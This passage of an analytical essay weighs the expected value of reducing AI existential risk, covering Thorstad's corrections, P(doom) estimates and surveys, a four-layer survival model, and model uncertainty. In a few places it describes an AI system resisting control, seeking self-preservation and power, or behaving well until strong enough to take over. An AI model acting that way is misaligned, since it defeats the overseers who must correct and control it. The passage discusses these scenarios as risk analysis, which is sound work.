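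The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century of human life. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but it also makes survival less valuable, because the survivors face the same danger again in the next century. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth no more than v, the value of one century of human life.

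If an analyst counts future generations, a reduction of a fixed number of percentage points, such as the 0.1 points in Gowers's calculation, is worth less when the risk is higher. A reduction of d is worth d × v/r, so 0.1 percentage points are worth 0.005v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 0.2%. Gowers counted only people alive at the time, so the level of risk made no difference in his calculation.

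Parfit's comparison changes too. If v is 10 billion lives and the risk is 20% per century, the expected future is 40 billion lives, so killing the last 1% of people is about five times as bad as killing the first 99%. With Bostrom's 10^16 lives, it would be more than a million times as bad.

Assuming that later centuries are more valuable raises the value of reducing risk mainly when humanity is likely to last long enough to reach them. Suppose the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from today, so that the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5v if the risk is 20% per century, and 49,950v if it is 0.2%. If all centuries are instead equally valuable, even cutting the risk in every future century by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of v at 20% risk.

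Under the simple model, the case for reducing the risk is still strong. If v is 10 billion lives, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a billion lives. But the model rules out arguing from a high P(doom) to a benefit so large that no ordinary good could compare with it.

### If the danger is temporary

The large figures return if the time of perils hypothesis is true, meaning that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and s in every century after that. A humanity that reaches safety has a future worth S = v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

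fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × S

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and never exceeds fv. In the second part, fr is the extra chance of surviving this century, (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones, and S is the prize. These are the values of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
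| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

Spending heavily on protection makes sense only if the danger is brief and the safety that follows is nearly complete. *High risk, low reward* compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The first will be safe if they survive the weekend, and should spend heavily on protection. The second has to survive a whole year, which is practically impossible, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

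A short period of danger also changes how pessimism about the risk affects the value of reducing it. If only this century is dangerous and the later risk is 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 2v when the risk is 2% and 20v when it is 20%. If there are N dangerous centuries, the benefit of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction rises until the risk per century, r, reaches about 1/N, and then falls. With five dangerous centuries, the benefit is greatest when the risk is around 20% per century.

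This matters for AI because much of the danger may come only once. Bostrom describes an earlier model that separates background risks, which accumulate over time, from the one-off risk of the move to superintelligence. An asteroid could strike in any century, but a civilisation that had safely built superintelligence might never face that risk again. The superintelligence might also protect it from other dangers. *High risk, low reward* rejects three other reasons for expecting safety (growing wisdom, rich societies spending more on protection, and settling other planets), but in a footnote it sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the danger. The simple model therefore can't settle the value of AI safety without an estimate of how likely that possibility is.

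### Cumulative and background risk

Thorstad's *Three mistakes* corrects the published estimates to see how much of each remains. The first mistake concerns Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of one percentage point, which yields 100 million lives only if it applies to the cumulative risk, the chance that extinction happens at some point in the billion years. Nobody alive today controls most of that risk. Even a one in 100 million chance of surviving for 10 million centuries requires a risk of about two in a million per century. That is some 100,000 times lower than 20%, so a reduction that sounds tiny is in fact enormous.

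Suppose instead that the 10^−8 reduction applies only to this century's risk, and that the risk is 20% in every later century. With Bostrom's billion lives per century, the simple model gives 10^−8 × 1 billion/0.2 = 50 lives.

The fall from 100 million lives to 50 also comes from correcting the second mistake, which is to ignore background risk, the chance that people saved from one danger will die from another. A 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie can be used to separate the two effects. It is for a $250 billion programme that permanently cuts the risk of biological extinction by a relative 1%, in a world where 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. If the biological risk is 2% per century, the programme costs 12.5 cents per year of life saved.

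Adding background risk to bring the total risk to 20% per century raises the cost 400-fold, to $50. Today's spending is unlikely to protect people thousands of centuries from now, and counting only the programme's effect in this century raises the cost to $250. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so the programme is more cost-effective than those charities after the first correction but less so after the second.

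Together, the two corrections remove a factor of 2,000 in this case. That factor depends heavily on the total risk. If the total risk is 1% per century and the biological risk is much smaller, accounting for background risk changes almost nothing, but counting only this century's effect still multiplies the cost by 100.

### Population dynamics

The third mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space is available. The average number of children per woman worldwide has fallen from more than five in 1965 to about 2.3, and it is well below two in most rich countries. Demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if it settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills humanity early. That is about three times the number of people alive today, and about six orders of magnitude below MacAskill's estimate of 5 × 10^16 for Earth.

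The projection could be wrong if groups that have many children come to make up most of the population, or if technology makes raising children much easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly even in those groups, and that washing machines and disposable nappies didn't stop the decline. Both points are reasonable for the next century or two, but they are weak evidence about the next million years.

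The correction is smaller for a population that spreads into space. Thorstad takes a model by Christian Tarsney in which people settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and slows the expansion by giving each new colony 1,000 years to grow before it sends out settlers. In the original model, spending $1 million on preventing extinction is better than spending it on global health at any extinction risk below 1.34% per century. With slower expansion, the risk has to be below about 0.145%, and at 1.34% spending on global health is 500 times as valuable. Thorstad concedes that digital minds designed to value expansion might come much closer to filling the available space than people would.

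Background risk and falling birth rates mostly remove the same people, those who would have lived in the distant future, so it would be wrong to multiply all these reductions together. A risk of 20% per century reduces MacAskill's 5 × 10^16 lives to 40 billion, and falling birth rates alone reduce them to between 20 and 30 billion. Applying both leaves somewhat fewer than 30 billion, about six or seven orders of magnitude below the original figure instead of twelve.

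### Replies to Thorstad

The blog post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* accepts much of this but answers that the corrections are too small. It supposes a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill everyone first, which together make preventing extinction only 100 times less valuable. A 1% chance that people will try to fill the universe reduces the value by another factor of 100. The total reduction of four orders of magnitude hardly matters when the starting estimate is 10^52 lives.

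The reply is right that even a modest chance of lasting safety can account for most of the expected value. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever, and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth (0.9 × 0.1v) + (0.1 × 160v), or about 16v, and nearly all of that comes from the 10% chance that the risk falls. The 0.1v from Thorstad's simple model is right only for someone who is almost certain that the risk will never fall.

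The post then argues that 10^52 is too low, because there might be a one in a trillion chance of vastly more happy minds, or some chance of infinitely many. A chance of infinitely many would make any finite correction irrelevant. But one commenter on the post objected that if any chance of an infinite future makes an action infinitely valuable, then practically every action is infinitely valuable. The calculation of 16v requires only a 10% credence in the time of perils hypothesis and a future of ordinary size.

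Another commenter pointed out that the argument began with the claim that technology endangers a huge future, but now also requires that technology can remove nearly all the danger and that people will then create an enormous population. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has little reason to accept the added claims. The post also suggests that a civilisation that will last only 10,000 years could create immense value quickly by running digital minds. This avoids the need for permanent safety but makes the argument depend even more on those minds.

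### Conclusions that need the large figures

The effect of all these choices is easiest to see on a single action. The table applies them to Gowers's reduction of 0.1 percentage points in this century's risk, and sets v at 10 billion lives where the calculation needs it:

| Who counts and how long humanity lasts | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| People alive today only | 8.2 million |
| People alive today and 20 to 30 billion more | 28 to 38 million |
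| Future centuries, with risk always at 20% | 50 million |
| Future centuries, with risk at 20% for two centuries and then 0.01% | 80 billion |
| Bostrom's 10^16 lives, with no later risk | 10 trillion |
| Bostrom's 10^52 lives, with no later risk | 10^49 |

The first three rows differ by at most a factor of about six. If a piece of AI safety work is worth its cost at 8.2 million expected lives, funders don't have to settle the argument about future generations before paying for it.

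Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make this case for the United States. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade. They propose a package of measures, including AI safety research, and judge that it would lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, enough to pass the US government's usual test of costs against benefits. About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive. The 0.1-point estimate is the weak point because it is the judgement of two people who favour the package, but counting a larger future population wouldn't make it more certain.

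Other policies can be justified only by the larger figures. Shulman and Thornley give the example of remote or underground colonies whose residents would be trained to rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe and would live permanently cut off from everyone else. Such colonies would do very little for most people alive today. Someone who values future generations enough could also justify deep cuts to pensions and medical care for a minuscule reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley see this as a reason for governments not to use the argument from future generations, since voters would reject such cuts. They would still have governments pay for the colonies if citizens were willing to fund them.

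Counting only present people doesn't always favour caution. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If launching it immediately carries a probability x of killing everyone, the average remaining life after a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if x is below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. These limits assume that the only alternative to launching now is never launching, and that a small chance of a very long life is as good as a certain shorter life of the same expected length. When Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, waiting often becomes worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years, because people die while they wait.

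If future generations count too, even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction could justify delaying AI for a century. Nearly everyone now alive would lose their chance of a longer life, but the delay would take up only one of the 10 million centuries in Bostrom's estimate for Earth. An argument for pausing AI for a few years can therefore rest on the interests of people alive today, but a century-long pause almost certainly can't be justified without counting people who don't yet exist.

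## How the probability is set when the models may be wrong

The calculations so far took the probability of catastrophe as given. People estimate it for AI by using their own judgement, surveying experts, or splitting the question into steps and multiplying the probabilities of each. Their estimates range from almost zero to 99%.

### Personal estimates

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Tom's Hardware reported that Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and personally estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

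In *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Maxwell (2026) reported that Hubinger also considered current risks low, and described the 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's sentence, which Shendruk (2026) quotes in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, does not include that condition. If 10% is the risk without safeguards, and there is an even chance that companies adopt safeguards that remove it, the overall risk is 5%.

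Shendruk calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", because nobody has measured or calculated it. By contrast, weather forecasters draw on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from over 100 years of flying. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that no field has a track record of predicting AI-caused extinction, yet most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job will take it for an expert estimate. According to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, recently told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

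The published figures are also estimates of different things. The table below draws on Shendruk and Harford; Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025); and *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025). The "AI forecasters" are AI systems that predict AI-caused disasters for the Automatic AI Risks Outlook project.

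| Who | Probability | Event and deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe, no deadline | Field |
| AI forecasters | Under 0.5% | AI kills about a billion people by 2030 | Harford |
| AI forecasters | Under 5% | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | Harford |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills everyone within ten years | Shendruk |
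| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Extinction, no deadline | Shendruk |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | More than 50% | "Existential threat", no deadline | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer | More than 95% | Extinction, no deadline | Shendruk |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99% | Existential catastrophe, no deadline | Field |

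Hinton's two figures could both be right, since only one has a deadline, but Hubinger's estimate conflicts with the AI forecasters'. If AI killed everyone by 2036, it would also have killed a billion people by 2050, so extinction by 2036 can't be more probable than a billion deaths by 2050. Someone who accepts the forecasters' 5% for a billion deaths therefore has to reject Hubinger's 10% for extinction. Even Hubinger's estimate is moderate in some circles, where, according to Gowers, people would not find a 30% chance of extinction within five years extreme.

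The critics are right that there are no data on extinction, but this doesn't justify a low probability any more than a high one. Price answers that risk managers often have to get probabilities from expert judgement, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself a choice. NASA had no large statistical trials before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, but its engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 launches, a thousand times what its managers were aiming for. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The engineers' judgement was useful, but they knew the machine, and nobody has yet seen the kind of AI system that is predicted to cause extinction.

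Harford worries instead that even an accurate forecast may be useless. A mainframe manufacturer once carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. A government that somehow knew that P(doom) was exactly 10% would still not know whether to ban a technology, test it or fund research on it.

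Harford sees some promise in asking forecasters about smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. People will be able to check those forecasts, and forecasters who do well on them might deserve more trust when they forecast larger losses. The method would work better for accidents and misuse than for an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over, because such a system might not cause any small disasters first.

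### Surveys of experts

A survey at least shows whether a probability estimate is unusual. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts in AI and forecasting about threats to humanity. Shendruk reports that specialists in existential risk gave the highest median for extinction by AI, 4.75% by 2100, but that individual answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%. AI Impacts sent a much larger survey to thousands of AI researchers, and roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

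Averaging such answers cancels errors that different people make independently, so Shendruk goes too far in saying that combining the answers turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". But averaging doesn't remove errors that people share, and people who have read the same few arguments about AI probably share many. The AI Impacts researchers themselves warned that experts in a subject often forecast it badly.

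Field ran a survey to find out why the experts disagree. Of the 1,090 people contacted, 111 replied, and their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as survival and power.

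Field suspects that unfamiliarity makes people less worried. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Knowing a subject's vocabulary also doesn't make someone right about it, and the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship where Field did the work.

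The survey is more informative about how belief relates to action. In it, 43% agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. These views are consistent, since a risk can be smaller than Hubinger says and still too large to ignore.

A government that wants a single number also has to choose how to combine its advisers' estimates. If one adviser puts the risk at 0.01% and another at 20%, the ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric mean of their odds, another common method, gives about 0.5%, so the choice of method alone changes the expected harm by a factor of about 20. The ordinary average makes sense if the government thinks one adviser is right but can't tell which, while the geometric mean makes sense if it thinks both are making noisy measurements of the same thing.

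### Four layers of survival

Another approach is to divide the question into smaller ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise is false, and the three philosophers describe four ways for this to happen:

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, and nobody manages to build such systems.
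- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying people.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy them.

They see serious difficulties with each. AI systems that help improve AI could get past a technical plateau, and even systems with only human-level ability might be dangerous if millions of them ran the economy and the armed forces. A ban would have to hold worldwide for a very long time, although each country and company would gain by breaking it. Alignment is difficult because people and AI systems may compete for resources, and because an AI system has reason to resist people who plan to control it. Oversight has to keep working as systems grow more capable, and one bad period could be enough to end it.

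Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. The probability is therefore the chance that the first layer fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on through the fourth. Cappelen and colleagues calculate it for several imaginary people, whose estimates of each layer's chance of success appear below:

| Person | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
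|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the four layers makes the pessimist's probability of destruction 6,561 times as high. Someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working gets a probability of destruction between about 32% and 81% (the paper prints 24% for the lower figure, but 0.75^4 is about 0.32).

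Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. If there is even a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will exist one day, anyone who puts the total risk below 5% has to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will then succeed. The arithmetic is right, and the model is more useful than a bare P(doom) because, with it, people who dismiss the risk have to say which layer they are relying on. But the 20% and the 75% are still judgements, and the model adds no data.

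Cappelen and colleagues' 5% is also not directly comparable with Hubinger's figure. They look ahead a few thousand years, and their "destruction" includes a drastic fall in population and a loss of human autonomy as well as extinction. Multiplying their 5% by 8.2 billion deaths would combine the probability of all these outcomes with the harm of extinction alone.

People can also easily put the wrong numbers into the model. Suppose someone gives the strong optimist and the pessimist equal credence. Averaging their inputs gives each layer a 50% chance of failing, and so a 6.25% chance of destruction, while averaging their conclusions gives nearly 33%. The higher figure is correct, because each failure is evidence that the pessimist was right. If the technical plateau fails, credence in the pessimist should rise from 50% to 90%, and the chance that the ban fails too becomes 82%. The formula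 allows for this because it uses the chance of each failure given the earlier ones, but someone who writes down 50% four times has probably not taken this into account.

### Layers that depend on one another

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a similar point about oversight. The best way to control a very powerful AI system may be to use other AI systems, but this works only if they are aligned. Grossi therefore divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats the two as equally likely. If alignment has failed, the methods that need it are useless, so the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%. The moderate optimist's risk rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.375%. Grossi then adds a third kind of oversight, which works by banning powerful AI. If the ban has already failed, this kind is useless too, and the risk rises to about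 10.4%.

Cappelen and colleagues could reply that their 50% for oversight already assumed that alignment had failed, so they had no reason to lower it again. Grossi's calculation also relies on treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no evidence about them, a principle Grossi admits is controversial. Still, the calculation shows how easily someone can report the chance that oversight works in general when the model requires the chance that it works after everything else has gone wrong.

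The layers can affect one another, and a single multiplication hides this. After several nuclear accidents, funding for nuclear research dried up, and Grossi suggests that this may have delayed safer reactors. An attempt to ban AI could similarly leave safety research out of date if someone builds a powerful system anyway. Suppose that, for the believer in alignment, a campaign raises the chance of a ban from 20% to 30% but lowers the chance of successful oversight after a failed ban from 40% to 30%. The total risk rises slightly, from 21.6% to about 22%, even though a ban has become more likely. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030 might also prevent the shock that would have led to a ban, and a stronger system could then destroy everyone in 2040.

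Grossi's most damaging objection concerns survival stories that nobody has thought of. If the moderate optimist adds a single fifth layer to cover them all and gives it a 50% chance of working, the risk halves to 3.125%. If that layer instead contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there may be no sensible basis for any number or range, which is known as Knightian uncertainty.

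The example mainly discredits the habit of assigning 50% to whatever is unknown. By counting four extra layers instead of one, the analyst raises the chance that something unforeseen will save humanity from 50% to almost 94% without learning anything new about the world. There may also be unforeseen dangers, which would raise the risk. Still, Grossi is right that the fall from 6.25% to 0.39% comes entirely from assumptions that no evidence can check, and it would cut the expected harm to a sixteenth.

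### When the argument itself may be flawed

All these models share a weakness that has a precise mathematical form. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. What its writers have actually calculated is the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then:

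P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Each product covers one possibility. Either the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway, or the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens.

Suppose the argument has only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The total probability is then just under one in a billion from the case where the argument is sound, plus 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, from the case where it is flawed. That comes to about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. In a world of 8.2 billion people, expected deaths rise from about 8 to about 8,200.

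A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide flaws into three kinds. The background theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The model can leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted at most 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the reactions of one form of lithium. Or someone can make an arithmetic mistake. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a life may depend on it.

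For example, physicists calculated that a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory had less than a two in a billion chance per year of creating a form of matter that would consume the planet. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they reported. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions for billions of years, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year.

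The hardest number to estimate in the formula is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A mistake in an engineer's proof that a bridge will stand does not make the bridge likely to fall. In applying their method to the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they consider it too bold to assume this without further argument. Many physicists would not find it bold at all. When critics object that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. A risk therefore counts only if there is some positive reason to think one option more likely to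 cause harm than the other.

With AI there are at least arguments of that kind, and model uncertainty affects people on both sides. The next table supposes that each person's reasoning has a 10% chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 5% if it is:

| Estimate if the reasoning is sound | Estimate after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.51% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 95% | 86% |

The optimist's estimate rises about fiftyfold, which raises expected deaths from 820,000 to about 42 million. The middle estimate barely changes. The pessimist's estimate falls by less than a tenth, but this nearly triples the chance of survival, from 5% to 14%. Very confident forecasts need equally strong support whether they predict doom or safety.

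An analyst who only multiplies the 10% by 0.9 has set P(X|not A) to zero, which repeats the double discount. The correction is also inappropriate if the figure already allows for bad reasoning. Hubinger's estimate is a personal credence and presumably includes Hubinger's own doubts, but the strong optimist's 0.01% came from a model, so it needs correcting.

An analyst can reduce the chance of a hidden flaw by finding several independent arguments for the same conclusion. Physicists did this for black holes in the later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued first that any black holes it produced would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case those produced by cosmic rays would be just as dangerous, yet the Earth has survived. If both claims were wrong, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can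 still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. No argument for the safety of superintelligent AI is as well tested as any one of these.

### One per cent of a very large number

In 2025 the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell applied this kind of reasoning to the value of preventing extinction. Someone might give 99% credence to a model in which a project is worth 1, and 1% to a model in which it is worth a million. The expected value is (0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × 1,000,000), or about 10,001. If their credence in the first model rises to 99.5%, the expected value is still about 5,001. Chappell concluded that one credible model with very high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, however many other credible models imply low ones.

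Chappell was responding to Thorstad's case against the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that the danger will soon pass for good. Thorstad had called the hypothesis probably false and the arguments for it inconclusive. Chappell replied that this isn't enough, and that critics have to show its probability is negligible. Thorstad's own model supports the reply. In that model, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 centuries of human life. A 10% credence that the risk will fall to 0.01% after two centuries raises that value to about 16 centuries, and a credence of one in 1,600 would be enough to double the original 0.1.

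Thorstad answered in December 2025 that Chappell was assigning convenient probabilities to claims without giving evidence for them. Anyone can play what Thorstad calls the naming game, which is to name a possible outcome with extreme stakes. Pascal's Wager holds that a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God, and the traditional reply is to name another possible god who punishes believers. Thorstad's modern equivalent is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and has to listen to Christmas carols forever. Naming such a future gives nobody a reason to plan for it, even if it would be extremely bad.

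Chappell had allowed for part of this by excluding cases in which an equally credible model has the opposite stakes. This exclusion greatly affects the result. If the project also has a 1% chance of being worth minus a million, the two large terms cancel and the project is worth about 1. If the chance of the bad outcome is 0.9% instead, the project is worth about 1,000. A supporter therefore has to compare the credible ways for a project to do great good with the credible ways for it to do great harm, which takes the kind of detailed argument Thorstad asked for.

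Thorstad also pointed out that very low probabilities are common. Of the countless detailed stories about the far future, at most 100 mutually exclusive ones can have a 1% chance each. The version of the time of perils hypothesis behind the largest estimates combines four claims: the risk is high now, it will drop within a few centuries, it will drop by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it will stay there for a million years or longer. If each claim has a 10% chance given the ones before, the probability that all four are true is one in 10,000, and a model with a value of one million adds 100 to the expected value. If each has a 1% chance, the probability is one in 100 million and the model adds only 0.01. Small disagreements about each claim therefore determine whether the hypothesis matters.

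Finally, each repetition of this move lowers the expected value. Someone who gives 1% to lasting safety, 1% to an enormous population and 1% to an ethical theory that counts all those people ends up with a combined probability of one in a million. A model with a value of a million then contributes only 1 to the expected value. A supporter who starts from Bostrom's 10^52 lives can repeat the move many more times and still have a large expected value, though eventually the combined probability becomes so low that it should be ignored under some decision theories.

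A commenter on the exchange tried to turn the charge of overconfidence around, arguing that a seemingly modest 10% credence in the time of perils hypothesis requires believing that the risk in some distant century, for people who get that far, may well be minute. The commenter later withdrew the objection after noticing that the expected future is infinite even if the risk falls only in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived. The size of the future then depends heavily on the starting risk. If the risk is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, people survive for an average of only about 16 of the next 10 million centuries. If it is 20%, 10%, 6.7% and so on, the average is more than 400,000. An enormous future therefore requires the risk to keep falling for a very long time, but not to drop suddenly to almost nothing.

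Chappell objected that Thorstad had misread the argument. He said the 1% was an illustration for people who already found the hypothesis credible, and that the argument was meant to expose a "best model fallacy", in which a person calculates expected value using only the model they think is most likely to be true. Someone who plans only for the most likely outcome makes the same mistake about events. Thorstad replied that professional philosophers know how expected value works, and that papers should not include personal probabilities that their arguments don't support.

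Chappell is right that showing a hypothesis is probably false doesn't settle the value of a project that would be enormously valuable if the hypothesis were true. A reader of Thorstad's conclusion could easily miss this. But accepting it still leaves the question Thorstad wanted to discuss, which is whether the credence should be 1%, one in 100,000 or far smaller. Chappell needs very little to support a future only a few times more valuable than the simple model implies, but no one has yet given an argument that would justify even a rough probability for one with 10^52 people.

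### Who has to prove what

When the evidence can't settle a probability, people tend to argue about which side bears the burden of proof. Price puts it on those who would dismiss the risk. The computer scientist Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, asks for "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". Bengio argues that nobody knows how to get an AI system that is smarter than people to behave as its developers intend, and that many reassurances are intuitions with no chain of reasoning behind them. Cappelen and colleagues present their survival stories partly as a way to make sceptics explain how humanity will survive.

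Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who make strong and initially implausible claims about the future. Chappell thinks neither side can treat its own starting point as the default, since each finds the other's assumptions implausible.

These demands conflict less than they seem to, because Bengio wants proof that the risk is negligible, while Thorstad wants proof that reducing it has astronomical value. A person can reasonably refuse to accept either claim without more evidence. Price's very crude limit for a tolerable risk was one in 10 million. For four equally reliable layers to bring the risk that low, each would need about a 98.2% chance of working even after the earlier ones had failed. Few people could defend that much confidence in a worldwide ban. But failing to prove that a risk is below one in 10 million doesn't prove that it is 10%.

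How much evidence a decision needs also depends on what it costs. On an expected harm view, a precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the harm and by the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes. If catching a heart attack is worth the cost of 100 tests, emergency room doctors should test anyone with more than a 1% chance of having one, even if they think the patient probably isn't.

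The same rule gives very different thresholds for different AI policies. These figures count only the 8.2 billion people alive today, and measure the cost of a policy by the number of deaths that would be equally bad:

| Cost of the policy | Needed probability if it removes all the risk | Needed probability if it removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deaths | 0.00012% | 0.0012% |
| 1 million deaths | 0.012% | 0.12% |
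| 100 million deaths | 1.2% | 12% |

Even someone quite sceptical of the risk should accept policies with few drawbacks, and Bengio's demand for strong evidence of safety is reasonable when the alternative is more research and monitoring. The policy with the greatest drawbacks might be a long delay that holds back new medicines. If the delay removed only a tenth of the risk, Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" might not be high enough to justify it. Its supporters would have to show both that the risk is high and that the delay would reduce it.

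High stakes lower the probability at which people should act, but they are not evidence that the catastrophe is more likely. If an analyst's evidence supports a 1% risk, but the analyst reports 5% to be safe because the harm would be so large, multiplying that 5% by 8.2 billion deaths counts the size of the harm twice and makes the expected harm five times too large.

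## Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

If a precaution is worth taking whenever the expected harm it prevents is greater than the burden it imposes, then even the smallest probability can justify acting when the harm is large enough. This rule is workable for emergency room doctors because the harm from a missed heart attack is limited to one life. It fails when someone can make the harm as large as they like by naming a bigger number.

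### Pascal's mugging

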